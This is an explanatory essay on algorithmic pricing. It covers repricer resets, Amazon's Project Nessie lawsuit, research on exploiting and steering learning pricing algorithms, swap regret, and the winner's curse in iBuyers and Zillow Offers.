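### Raising prices so that rivals follow

Vendors address that problem with resetting. A seller that jumps from its minimum price to its maximum loses sales for a while. But a rival with an undercut rule will follow to just below the new price, and both sellers then earn higher margins while their prices fall again.

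Musolff tested whether resetting works by tracking 8,114 offers in markets with two to five serious competitors around the date the sellers switched it on. Competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%.

Competitors' prices rose more slowly than the resetting seller's. That seller's highest daily price rose about 13% at once, while competitors' highest prices had barely moved after a month. They were up about 3% after two months and 8% after three. A rival's undercutting rule should respond within minutes or hours, so mechanical following can't be the whole explanation. Competitors may have gradually changed their own settings, though the data do not establish this. Market prices had also drifted up about 2% in the two months before resetting began, so a small part of the later rise may have had another cause.

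The effects on competitors were weaker and less clear in more crowded markets. One possible reason, based on the model, is that two sellers whose rules undercut the lowest price on the page keep responding to each other when a third seller raises its price to its maximum. Neither follows the increase, so the third seller only loses sales. Many sellers in crowded markets also have no repricer, so their prices do not respond at all.

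Cycling was rare in Musolff's data, even among products with at least one repricer user. The detection method was deliberately strict, requiring at least seven downward steps between peaks and at least four cycles in a row, so it missed some real cycles. A person can also learn to recognise the sawtooth pattern on a price chart.

### Resetting while customers sleep

A reset costs the most when many people are shopping. Sellers can make it almost free by resetting at night.

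Suppose two sellers have undercut each other down to $12 by midnight, and the second seller's software updates once a day, at 6 a.m. The first seller raises its price to $20 at 2 a.m. The second seller keeps the featured offer at $12, but few customers are awake to buy. At 6 a.m. its software detects the $20 price and raises the second seller's price to $19.99. The first seller then undercuts that by a cent, and the day's competition starts from about $20 instead of $12.

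The high price has to last until the rival's software reads it. If the first seller had returned to $12 at five o'clock, there would have been no higher price for the rival's software to follow in the morning update. If the rival updates within minutes, a much shorter reset is enough.

Vendors sell price resets as a standard feature. Musolff found one product with a "Smart Price Reset" that raises the price to its maximum in the hours with the fewest past sales, "in order to help drive prices up". Another calls its version "Sleep Mode". A third offers a "Yo-Yo" rule, with an example setting that holds the price at its maximum for 20 minutes in every 180. In a typical day-long cycle in the data, the price jumps between 2 and 5 a.m. Chicago time and comes down when the next day begins.

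The second seller's software has followed its instructions exactly, and the seller earns more as a result, at the expense of customers who buy during the day. Rivals can also steer software that learns from experience, but this takes different methods because they have to shape what it learns.

### How high the cycle goes

In Musolff's model, a seller with a cycle rule faces one with an undercut rule, and the cheaper seller makes all the sales. The cycling seller chooses the cycle's lowest and highest prices. A longer cycle means fewer resets, and so fewer periods in which that seller sells nothing, but a shorter one keeps the price closer to the level that earns the most.

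Sellers in the simulated market have no costs, and customers buy 20 minus the price. A monopolist would charge 10 and earn 100 per period. If the price falls by 1 each period and a reset takes one period, the best cycle runs from about 14 down to about 6. This calculation treats the fall as smooth for simplicity. The average price on the way down is 10, the monopoly price. Musolff proves that the average always equals the monopoly price when profit falls equally on either side of that price.

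The undercutting seller earns about 51 per period and the one that resets earns about 42, because the undercutter makes all the sales during each reset. Together they earn about 94, close to what a monopolist would earn, although they have made no agreement. For half of the fall in price, customers pay more than a monopolist would charge.

The prediction for a whole marketplace is lower, because cycles need one seller of each kind. If a share *s* of sellers use undercut rules and the rest use cycle rules, a random pair contains one of each with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). All other pairs end at cost. The long-run average price is therefore

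cost + 2*s*(1 − *s*) × (monopoly price − cost).

The average price is highest when the two rules are equally common, and even then it is only halfway between cost and the monopoly price. With 80% undercutters, it is about a third of the way from cost to the monopoly price.

The model also shows why early evidence can mislead. If cycle rules cost sellers sufficiently more than undercut rules, and prices end up higher than they began, the average price rises, then dips below its starting level as undercutters spread, then climbs as more sellers begin to cycle. The price falls Musolff measured after adoption could be part of this dip. They could also be permanent, because the forecast of a later rise assumes that the available rules stay the same and that sellers meet in pairs.

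### A faster seller and a slower one

Prices can rise without any cycle if one seller updates more often than another. In Brown and MacKay's model, firms differ in how often they can change prices, and can commit to software that responds automatically. A slower firm then knows that rivals will respond to any price it sets before it can change its price again.

In the two-seller example, this changes the slower seller's choice, assuming it knows the faster seller's rule and picks its own best price given that rule.

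| Faster seller's rule | Slower seller's price | Faster seller's price | Slower seller's profit | Faster seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (both choose at once) | 1.56 | 1.56 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Best response | 1.63 | 1.58 | 2.45 | 2.48 |
| Stay 5% below the slower seller | 2.02 | 1.92 | 2.52 | 2.66 |
| Match the slower seller | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.60 | 2.60 |

When the faster seller best-responds to the slower one's price, both prices rise only slightly, as in the earlier calculation. They rise far more when it follows a crude rule, such as staying 5% below the slower seller's price. If the slower seller cuts its price, the faster one will cut too, so the cut wins few customers. The slower seller therefore prefers a high price, even though it knows its rival will always be cheaper.

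Both sellers earn more than at the Nash price without having agreed to anything. The faster seller gains more, and customers pay for both sellers' gains. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* stresses that a single firm with a superior algorithm can start this kind of harm.

The result holds only if the slower seller understands its rival's pricing rule. If it instead kept best-responding to the last price it saw, while the rival stayed 5% below it, it would settle at about 1.54, slightly under the Nash price, rather than raise its price to 2.02.

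### When following pays

A firm that follows its rivals' prices does not always earn more than they do. In *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, Normann and Sternberg (2023) ran laboratory markets in which people competed with a firm whose algorithm followed the other firms' prices, and that firm earned less than its rivals. A follower changes its price only after a rival does, so a rival that cuts its price takes sales from it until its next update. In the table above, the faster seller responds before its rival can take any sales this way, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

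Evidence from petrol stations suggests that the effect of pricing software also depends on whether rivals have it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German stations after the software became widely available there. In local markets with two stations, margins rose only where both had adopted it. If the software's main benefit were better demand forecasts, a single adopter should have gained too. The pattern is consistent with the software changing how stations compete. But the researchers had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices.

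### When people choose the rules

People still have to choose a repricer's settings, and the dashboard can influence their choices. Hillenbrand and colleagues tested this with the laboratory dashboard described earlier. Each participant designed a rule, which then played 50 periods against another participant's rule. Prices ran from 2 to 10, there were no costs, and the cheaper seller made the one sale available in each period. The two sellers took turns changing their prices. Participants played five such games and could redesign their rules only between games.

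Any price from 2 to 10 can last in this game if both rules punish undercutting. Two sellers that both charge 10 earn 5 each per period on average. If one cuts to 9, it earns 9 for one period. Once the other matches, each earns 4.5 per period, and after eight such periods the first seller has lost its extra profit.

Hillenbrand and colleagues gave some participants the plain dashboard and others versions with the vendor features mentioned earlier: warnings about price wars, advice from a language model, or ready-made strategies. Most of these changes raised market prices. Average prices were highest when the dashboard offered a tit-for-tat strategy, which matches a rival's price. Adding advice from a language model or a fuller menu of strategies did not raise prices further, though the fuller menu led participants to choose rules that were harder to exploit.

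Prices stayed roughly level during a game. The increases came mostly from higher starting prices and more lenient rules, so the important decision came before the software ran. This suggests that a vendor can raise prices across a market through its default settings, without relaying any messages between its customers. The vendor also has a motive to do so, since sellers stuck in a price war may cancel their subscriptions. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale has a similar motive. However, real sellers can revise their rules at any time and usually face more than one rival.

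### Project Nessie

The largest legal dispute about getting rivals' software to follow a company's prices involves Amazon. In September 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued the company for illegally maintaining monopolies, and part of the case concerns a pricing tool code-named Project Nessie.

The FTC alleges that Nessie identified products for which other online stores would follow an Amazon price increase, and that Amazon raised its prices on those products. It says this cost American households more than a billion dollars. Amazon replies that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool, as PYMNTS's *Amazon Fails to Secure Early Victory in California Antitrust Case* reports. Amazon says the tool was meant to stop its price matching from producing prices "so low that they were unsustainable", and that it stopped using the tool several years ago.

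The two-seller example shows why it would be valuable to predict which rivals will follow a price increase. If one seller raises its price from the Nash price to 2.08 and its rival follows, the first seller's profit rises from 2.44 to 2.60. If the rival doesn't follow, the first seller's profit falls to 2.17. An increase that lasts one period therefore raises expected profit only if the chance of being followed is above about 62%. A seller that could identify the products above that threshold would profit from raising their prices, even if raising the price of every product would lose money.

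Amazon's explanation is also possible. Two retailers that undercut or match each other's discounts can end up with prices below cost, and a firm might reasonably raise its price to escape this. But that increase would work the same way as a reset and would also depend on rivals following, so the mechanism alone can't settle the dispute. The answer depends on which products the tool selected and whether their prices ended above the competitive level or merely returned to it.

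Recent data show Amazon more often as a follower. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Amazon Can Shape Prices by Responding to Rivals* summarises a 2026 working paper by doctoral candidate Eunsun Kim. From November 2024 to June 2025, Kim recorded the prices of 216 products at Amazon, Walmart and other large retailers about every two hours. Amazon raised a price in roughly 10% of cases when no rival had just done so, and in more than 30% shortly after a rival's increase. In the stricter of two tests, its response was about 3.5 times as large as that of the other big retailers as a group. Two weeks later, two-thirds of the increases that Amazon matched were still in place, compared with about half of those it had not matched.

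A shared cause, such as a supplier's price rise, could explain some of this. Kim also simulated two Q-learning retailers and gave one two advantages: a larger share of customers when prices were equal, and more reliable responses to price changes. That retailer eventually matched more than 80% of its rival's price increases, compared with about 15% when neither had an advantage. The rival took the risk of raising its price first, but the advantaged retailer got most of the extra profit.

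None of this confirms or refutes the allegation about Nessie. Kim collected the data after the date when Amazon says it stopped using the tool, and takes no position on whether the retailers colluded.

No trial has yet tested the allegation either. In autumn 2024, Judge John Chun let the FTC's federal claims go ahead and dismissed some of the states' claims, according to ABC News' *Judge rules the FTC can proceed with antitrust lawsuit against Amazon*. A court at that stage has to assume that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling was not a finding against Amazon. In March 2025, Law360 reported that New Jersey and Pennsylvania had permanently lost their state-law claims over the price-increase project.

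The FTC's own claim remained, and in October 2026 Amazon asked the judge to remove it from the case (Riley, 2026). By December, each side was opposing the other's attempt to narrow the trial, according to Koenig's *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial* (2026). Economists for both sides briefed the judge that month and disagreed about the effects of Amazon's pricing policies. The judge will decide the case without a jury. MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025) gives the trial date as March 29, 2027, and an October 2026 attempt to delay it failed.

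## Exploiting an algorithm that learns

Unlike a repricer, which follows a rule that somebody chose in advance, a learning algorithm develops its own rule from experience, and its owner may not know what that rule is. A rival can still discover it by changing its own price and recording what the algorithm does next. Once the rival can predict those reactions, it can plan several price changes ahead.

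Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, simulated this kind of attack on three Q-learning programs from earlier research, one by Tesauro and Kephart, one by Klein, and one by Calvano and colleagues. In Calvano and colleagues' widely cited 2020 experiments, two copies of a Q-learning program settled on high prices. Without being programmed to do so, they kept prices high and, if one copy cut its price, the other cut too, and prices then climbed slowly back.

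### Mapping the reactions

Rocher and colleagues trained each program against a copy of itself, then froze it so that it stopped learning, and replaced the copy with an attacker. The frozen program's next price depended only on the two current prices. With 25 price levels, there were 625 possible pairs.

The attacker starts with no knowledge of the program's rule, so it tries prices at random and records how the program responds to each pair of prices. It needs to visit each pair only once because the frozen program always responds to the same pair in the same way. When no new pair is one move away, the attacker takes the shortest known route to the nearest pair it has not visited. It ends up with a map of which pairs it can reach from any other pair.

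The attacker then searches the map for the loop of price pairs with the highest average profit, moves to that loop and keeps repeating it. A loop can include a round that earns the attacker very little, if that round causes the program to charge a high price in the next one. Resetting against a repricer works the same way, except that here the attacker computes the sequence.

Mapping took at most 1,753 steps against Tesauro and Kephart's program, 1,464 against Klein's and 1,562 against Calvano and colleagues'. The attacker was certain to have found the loop with the highest combined profit for both sellers after 420, 438 and 1,451 steps respectively. In practice, 1,753 steps would take about six days if the rival updates its price every five minutes, and almost five years if it updates once a day. Exploring also costs money because the attacker has to charge many unprofitable prices, though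 it could do much of this at night, when few people are buying.

### Taking the sales or sharing them

Rocher and colleagues ran the attacker in two modes. In the first it tried to maximise its own profit, and in the second it tried to maximise the average of both sellers' profits. The table also shows what two copies of each program earned against each other.

| Target program | Two copies (each seller's profit) | Attacker maximises its own profit (target, attacker) | Attacker maximises both profits (target, attacker) |
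|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | 0.002, 0.003 | 0.000, 0.600 | 0.300, 0.300 |
| Klein | 0.091, 0.091 | 0.000, 0.243 | 0.091, 0.091 |
| Calvano and colleagues | 0.278, 0.233 | 0.229, 0.363 | 0.255, 0.255 |

In the first two markets, the cheaper seller gets every sale. The attacker kept its price below the target's, so the target earned nothing. In the third market, some customers still buy from the more expensive seller, which limited the damage.

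A manager whose profits collapse will probably change the pricing program or switch it off, which would make the attacker's map useless. The second mode avoids this by making the target profitable too. The attacker can't see the target's profit, so it uses its own profit from when the two prices were reversed as an estimate. This estimate works only if both sellers have the same costs and equally popular products.

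The second mode worked best against Tesauro and Kephart's program. Both sellers earned 0.300, so the target's managers would see a healthy profit and have no obvious reason to intervene. Customers paid 0.60 in both modes, and only the split between the sellers changed. In Klein's market, customers paid about half as much when the attacker shared the profits as when it kept them.

The comparison with two copies makes the other two results less striking. Klein's program earned 0.091 whether it faced a copy of itself or an attacker that shared. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the combined profit was also almost the same in both cases. The attack therefore did not raise profits in these markets above what two copies already earned, but it does let a seller reach the same result without using the same software as its rival.

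Managers might also fail to notice an attacker that keeps the profits. Tesauro and Kephart's program had earned almost nothing against its copy, so its profit barely changed when it earned nothing against the attacker. Rocher and colleagues tested a third goal, in which the attacker maximised its own profit but kept the target's within 0.04 of its earlier level. The attacker earned 0.600, 0.186 and 0.360 against the three programs. In two of the three markets, this was nearly as much as it earned without the limit. Rocher and colleagues still expect equal profits to last longer, because managers who compare themselves with the attacker would see that it earns far more.

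### Retraining and other limits

The target's owner can respond by retraining the program against the attacker. After the first attack, Rocher and colleagues simulated five rounds in which the target retrained and the attacker then mapped it again. Retraining restored some of the target's profit, but each new map let the attacker exploit it again. Both sellers' profits tended to fall as the rounds went on, and in Tesauro and Kephart's market both were soon earning nothing. The falling profits give the attacker another reason to share. Customers would presumably gain, since sellers earn nothing in that market only when prices are close to cost.

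The attack depends on the target staying frozen while the attacker maps it. Real pricing software may keep learning, or also respond to stock levels and the time of day, so the same pair of prices would not always produce the same reaction. Demand in the simulations was also fixed, with no random variation. With three sellers and 25 price levels, the attacker has to map 15,625 combinations, compared with 625 with two sellers. Against two frozen rivals, the attacker still took nearly all of the profit in the two markets where the cheapest seller gets every sale, but slightly less than half in Calvano and colleagues' market. Sharing worked much worse with three sellers in Tesauro and Kephart's market, where none of them earned more than 0.044.

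The law may not cover the second mode, because only one firm plans it and nobody makes an agreement. Rocher and colleagues suggest that if the target's managers knew a rival was manipulating their program, a court in the European Union might treat the arrangement as a concerted practice, which competition law prohibits.

### Leading a rival that best-responds

To lead its rival, a seller only needs to know that the rival will best-respond. The rival's algorithm can still be learning, and the seller does not need a map of 625 price pairs. Economists call this Stackelberg leadership. The leader commits to a way of pricing, and the follower picks its best response. The most the leader can earn this way is its Stackelberg value.

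In the two-seller example, as calculated earlier, the leader charges 1.63 and earns 2.446, while the follower charges 1.58 and earns 2.484. Both earn more than the Nash profit of 2.441, but the follower gets about nine-tenths of the combined gain because it benefits from the leader's higher price while raising its own only slightly. The follower would have no reason to object if it discovered that the other seller was leading it.

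Buyers lose about 0.125 per period through higher prices and purchases they no longer make. This is more than twice the 0.047 that the sellers together gain, although neither price is more than 5% above the Nash price. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, points out that an outsider can't distinguish a leader of this kind from an ignorant seller that charges too much.

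### Extortion

A follower may also gain by cooperating with a rival that takes most of the benefit. Press and Dyson (2012) proved this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Rocher and colleagues cite the paper as a forerunner of their attack.

The game is easy to restate in terms of prices. In each round, two sellers each choose a high or a low price. They earn 3 each if both choose high and 1 each if both choose low. If they choose differently, the cheaper seller earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Suppose the first seller picks its next price at random, with odds that depend on the previous round:

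| Previous round | Chance that the first seller charges the high price |
|---|---|
| Both charged high | 11/13 |
| Only the first seller charged high | 1/2 |
| Only the second seller charged high | 7/26 |
| Both charged low | 0 |

With these odds, the first seller's long-run profit exceeds 1 by three times as much as the second seller's, whatever the second seller does. If the second seller always charges the low price, both earn 1. If it charges the high price at random half the time, it earns 1.52 and the first seller earns 2.56. If it always charges the high price, it earns 1.91 and the first seller earns 3.73.

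A learner that gradually shifts towards whatever earns it more will therefore move towards always charging the high price, which is also best for the first seller. To do better, the second seller needs to model its rival and understand that the first seller chose this rule and could change it. It can then keep charging the low price until the first seller offers better terms. Holding out costs the second seller 0.91 a round compared with giving in, but costs the first seller 2.73.

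Extortion also works badly once it becomes common. If both sellers use the rule, each one's gain above 1 must be three times the other's, so both gains are zero. A seller can therefore profit from extortion only if its rivals adapt to it without using the same rule.

### Regret and swap regret

Computer scientists have studied more generally what a rival that plans ahead can gain from an algorithm that never stops learning. They find that the gain depends on which kind of regret the algorithm keeps low.

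Write u(p, r) for a seller's profit when it charges p and its rival charges r. Over a series of rounds t, in which the seller charged pₜ and the rival rₜ, ordinary regret is

the largest value, over all fixed prices p, of Σ u(p, rₜ) − Σ u(pₜ, rₜ).

Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each price the seller used. If f is any rule that assigns a replacement to every price, swap regret is

the largest value, over all rules f, of Σ u(f(pₜ), rₜ) − Σ u(pₜ, rₜ).

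Suppose the cheaper seller makes one sale a day and prices are whole euros. The rival charges 10 on half of the days and 6 on the others. The learner charges 8 when the rival charges 10, and 5 when the rival charges 6, earning 6.50 a day on average. The best fixed price would have been 5, which earns 5 a day, so the learner has no ordinary regret. But if it had charged 9 every time it charged 8, it would have earned an extra euro on half of the days, so its swap regret is 0.50 a day.

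An algorithm has no swap regret if this daily average shrinks towards zero over time. This is the stricter standard, because choosing one fixed price for all rounds is a special case of a replacement rule.

### Steering a learner with a long memory

Many common algorithms that have no ordinary regret are "mean-based", which means they nearly always choose the action that would have earned the most over all rounds so far. Versions of EXP3, the type of program that Bramante ran on a real marketplace, are mean-based. Because old rounds count as much as recent ones, a rival can build up a good record for an action and then make it a bad choice while the algorithm still chooses it.

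*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017), by Braverman, Mao and colleagues, showed how a seller can exploit an automated bidder that learns. In a simplified version, an item is worth 10 to the buyer. The seller gives it away for 100 rounds, then charges 20 for the next 100. By the end of the free rounds, the buyer has gained 1,000 from buying. Each later purchase loses 10, but the total stays positive until the last round, so the buyer keeps buying. Overall, it pays 2,000 for 200 items worth 2,000.

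A seller that knew the item was worth 10 could have earned the same by charging 10 every time. Steering can earn more than a fixed price when the item's worth changes from round to round and only the buyer can see it. If the item is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2, its average worth is 1.50, but the best fixed price earns an average of only 1 per round. Braverman and colleagues proved that a seller can collect almost the full 1.50 from a mean-based buyer by using an auction with several bidding options and carefully timed prices. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to auctions with several such buyers.

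In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) moved from auctions to games in general. They proved that, under mild conditions, a planner can earn close to its Stackelberg value against any learner with no ordinary regret. It can do this by repeating the same mix of actions until the learner settles on its best response. In some games, the planner can earn much more against a mean-based learner by changing its actions over time.

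Their example is an abstract game in which the planner chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell lists the planner's payoff first. The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner's Stackelberg value is zero. The planner earns 2 only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but the learner will play Middle if it expects Bottom most of the time.

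Suppose the planner plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. After the first half, the learner's totals are +50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right, so it is playing Left. Left then loses 1 per round against Bottom, and after 50 more rounds its total falls below Right's, so the learner switches to Right. Middle is now the best choice in every round, but its total takes the rest of the game to recover from its early losses. The planner earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or 0.90 per round over the whole game.

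The learner's total payoff is zero, the same as it would have earned by always playing Middle or always playing Right. It therefore has no ordinary regret, and a manager who checked only that measure would conclude that the algorithm had worked. But if it had played Middle every time it actually played Right, it would have earned 450 more.

### Which learners resist

Deng and colleagues identified three situations in which a planner can't earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run:

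- one side's gain is always the other side's loss
- the learner has only two actions
- the learner has no swap regret

Most pricing problems don't meet the first two conditions, because sellers can gain together at buyers' expense and usually have many possible prices, so swap regret is the practical defence. Hartline explains that in a game like the one above, a learner with no swap regret in effect keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it used each action. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record, from which it soon learns that Middle would have done better.

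*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), by Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, proved that this defence is also necessary. For any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which a planner can earn more than its Stackelberg value. That game may have many actions and may not resemble a market, so the result does not mean that every such pricing algorithm is easy to exploit. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) calculated the most that a planner could earn against any no-regret algorithm, and found games in which no strategy earns that much against a mean-based one.

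In the two-seller example, the gains from steering are small. If the second seller best-responds to the average of all the first seller's past prices, the first seller does best by starting high and slowly lowering its price. This earns it about 2.450 per period, compared with 2.446 for a leader that holds its price steady. A seller has much more to gain from steering where a small price difference decides who gets the sale.

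Resisting exploitation requires more rounds of learning. The standard method runs one ordinary learner for each possible price and combines their recommendations. According to Hartline's bounds, an algorithm with 25 prices needs about 130,000 rounds to guarantee that its average regret is below 1% of the maximum profit. The same guarantee for swap regret takes 25 times as long, or about 3.2 million rounds. These worst-case figures assume that the seller learns after each round what every other price would have earned. A real seller usually learns only what its own price earned, which makes learning slower still.

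### High prices without threats

A planner can't earn more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with no swap regret, but this does not protect buyers, because leadership alone can produce very high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this in a market where two sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one makes the sale. Buyers will pay any price up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1, while the Nash price is close to zero.

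The first seller runs any algorithm with no ordinary regret. The second ignores the first and picks a price at random from the whole range in every round. If the first seller charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.50, so the algorithm learns to charge about 0.50 and earns 0.25. The second seller makes the sale when its random price is below 0.50, and earns 0.125 on average. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, many times the competitive price, even though the second seller only picks prices at random.

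The second seller can do better with a different mix of prices, chosen so that the first seller earns the same amount, c, at every price from c to 1. This requires the chance that the second seller's price is above a given price p to be c/p. A slight adjustment then makes a price just below 1 the first seller's best choice. The second seller undercuts that price most of the time and earns c × ln(1/c), which is highest when c is 1/e, or about 0.37. At that value, it charges the top price about 37% of the time and spreads its other prices between 0.37 and 1.

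Each seller then earns about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74. This calculation treats prices as continuous, but it agrees with what Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed for markets with up to 200 price levels. For all markets of this kind, they could prove only that the second seller earns at least about 0.01 per round.

They also proved that if the first seller's algorithm has no swap regret and the second uses its best fixed mix of prices, neither can gain more than a vanishing amount by switching to any other algorithm. The second seller never reacts to the first, so it can't be threatening to punish a price cut. This contradicts a common view in economics that prices stay high only if sellers threaten each other or fail to maximise their profits, a view that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues attribute to Harrington and to Calvano and colleagues.

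By contrast, prices become competitive if both sellers use learning algorithms with no swap regret. In this market, the same happens if both use mean-based algorithms with no ordinary regret. The proof for mean-based algorithms gives little indication of how soon this happens, because its bound with 20 price levels is more than 10⁷⁸ rounds.

The model favours high prices in one respect, since no buyer ever refuses to buy. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found similar results when the more expensive seller keeps some customers, if buyers are sensitive enough to price differences. But total sales were fixed in that version too. Each seller could also see how likely its rival was to charge each possible price, which real sellers would have to estimate.

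Researchers disagree about whether to call this collusion. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, Hartline argues that collusion takes two parties, and that a seller must always be able to avoid it by its own choice. He would allow only pricing algorithms that have no swap regret. He and his colleagues have found a way to check for this without seeing the code. The second seller's random pricing would fail that test. Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, doubts the solution is so simple. He says a seller can have regret just by being "kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal.

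## Automated offers to sellers who know more

An algorithm that buys things such as houses can lose money even if nobody studies its rules or steers what it learns. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so an acceptance is evidence that the algorithm overestimated the value. If the algorithm doesn't account for this, its estimates can be right on average across all the houses it values and still be too high on average across the houses it buys.

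Economists distinguish two versions of the problem. In the winner's curse, several buyers compete, and the one that overestimates an item's value the most tends to win. In adverse selection, sellers know something that buyers don't, and the owners of the worst items are the keenest to accept an average price.

### Why the highest of four fair estimates is too high

Suppose a house is worth $300,000 to any buyer, and four companies independently estimate its value. Each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between $270,000 and $330,000, so the average error is zero. Each company offers $15,000 less than its estimate, and the owner takes the highest offer.

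Four random draws divide a range, on average, into five equal gaps, so the error in the highest estimate averages four-fifths of the way from −$30,000 to +$30,000, or +$18,000. On average, the winner pays $303,000 and loses $3,000. It loses money on about 68% of such purchases, although none of the four companies has a biased estimate.

With n buyers, the winner's expected error is $30,000 × (n − 1)/(n + 1). A company that subtracts this amount from its estimate will break even.

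| Number of buyers | Winner's expected error | Winner's average profit if everyone subtracts $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $15,000 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 3 | $15,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $18,000 | −$3,000 |
| 9 | $24,000 | −$9,000 |
| 19 | $27,000 | −$12,000 |

The discount a company needs to break even on a house grows as rivals arrive, even though losing houses to them may tempt the company to offer more. The discount also depends on how many other offers the owner has collected, which the company may not know.

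Testing the algorithm on past sales will not reveal the problem, because those tests include houses whose owners would have refused the offer. A commentary in GeekWire argues that a house-buying algorithm can look profitable on historical data and still lose money once owners choose which offers to accept. A better test compares estimates with resale prices for only the houses the company bought, but the company cannot run it until it has resold them.

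### A defect that only the owner knows about

Now suppose the four companies subtract $18,000 and break even. Their algorithms cannot distinguish between 100 houses, but 20 of the houses have a hidden defect, such as badly laid insulation, that reduces their value to $280,000. The owners know which houses these are.

If all 100 owners sold, the average house would be worth $296,000, and the companies could break even again by subtracting another $4,000. But the owner of a sound house can list it with an agent and get about $300,000. If half of these owners do so, 40 sound houses and 20 defective ones remain. Their average value is about $293,300, so the companies lose an average of about $2,700 per purchase. If they cut their offers again, more owners of sound houses will leave. In the extreme case, only owners of defective houses will sell to the companies, and the right offer is $280,000.

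Some owners of sound houses will accept a low offer because they need to move quickly, which can stop the market from shrinking that far. A thorough inspection would also find the defect, but it takes time, and these companies' main selling point is a quick sale.

### What iBuyers bought

iBuyers are companies that use automated valuations to make cash offers for houses within hours. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) studies iBuyer transactions in five US markets, including Phoenix and Dallas, from 2013 to 2018.

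The iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers paid for similar houses in the same zip code and quarter, or about $9,000 less on an average house. They resold at prices 1.6% higher than other sellers got, for a gross spread of about 5% before costs such as repairs, interest and staff. Lower quality alone is unlikely to explain the discount, because the iBuyers rarely renovated much and worse houses would also have resold for less. The discount looks more like a charge for a quick sale.

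Recorded features such as size and age, together with the local market at the time, explained over 80% of the variation in prices in iBuyers' transactions, but only 68% in other transactions. Other buyers were apparently also pricing things that are hard to record, such as the view or a neighbour's neglected house. The iBuyers seem to have known that they were missing such things, because they avoided the quarter of houses that were hardest to value from recorded features. They earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-value houses they did buy.

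Buchak and colleagues then built a model of a housing market in which some owners are more impatient than others and some houses need repairs that only the owner knows about. They calibrated it to 2018, when iBuyers had about 5% of sales. When the simulated iBuyer could no longer tell which houses needed repairs, its share fell to just above 1%. When it took 90 days to complete a purchase instead of 15, its share fell to almost nothing.

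In an article for Columbia Business School, Piskorski, one of the researchers, writes that a valuation error just above 5% of a home's value can make an iBuyer's market share collapse. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 reports that its public home-value estimate had a median error of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for homes that were not. An asking price presumably makes the estimate much more accurate, and most owners who sell to an iBuyer have not set one. These figures do not measure the accuracy of Zillow's purchase offers, though, because the company had other information when it made them.

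When Buchak and colleagues sped up the simulated market so that houses typically sold in about 30 days, the iBuyer's share dropped close to zero, and about 80% of the houses it bought after rating them as good needed repairs. An owner who can sell within a month has little reason to accept a lower price for a quick sale, so owners mostly accept the offers that overvalue their houses.

### Zillow Offers

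The property website Zillow bought, renovated and resold houses through a business called Zillow Offers. It wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024). The order summarises allegations by investors suing the company, who say that offer prices originally came from an algorithm and specialist pricing analysts.

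Fortune (2022) reports that Zillow Offers helped Zillow to a record profit of $52 million in the first quarter of 2021. That October, Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year. It blamed a renovation backlog and "operational capacity constraints" (National Mortgage Professional, *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*, 2021).

On November 2, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It had bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The write-down averages about $31,000 per home bought that quarter.

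The company's Homes segment, which consisted mostly of Zillow Offers, lost about $118 million before tax in the first half of the year and $422 million in the third quarter. Zillow later reported a fourth-quarter loss of $342 million, bringing the year's total to $881 million. These figures include interest and running costs as well as overpayment. Shareholders and laid-off employees were harmed, and owners who had accepted inflated offers gained.

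### Did the pricing staff lose their say?

The best-supported reports describe managers raising the algorithm's prices. In 2021 Zillow started Project Ketchup, whose name was a pun on catching up with its competitor Opendoor. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, examined the failure. The blog Views by the Bay (2021) quotes the Journal as reporting that Zillow planned to offer prices well above those its algorithm and analysts had picked.

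In a complaint published by the law firm KTMC (2026), the investors similarly allege that executives thought the pricing model was setting prices too low for the market, causing Zillow to miss its volume targets. They allege that the company then added "overlays" to the algorithm's prices while telling the market that the model itself had improved.

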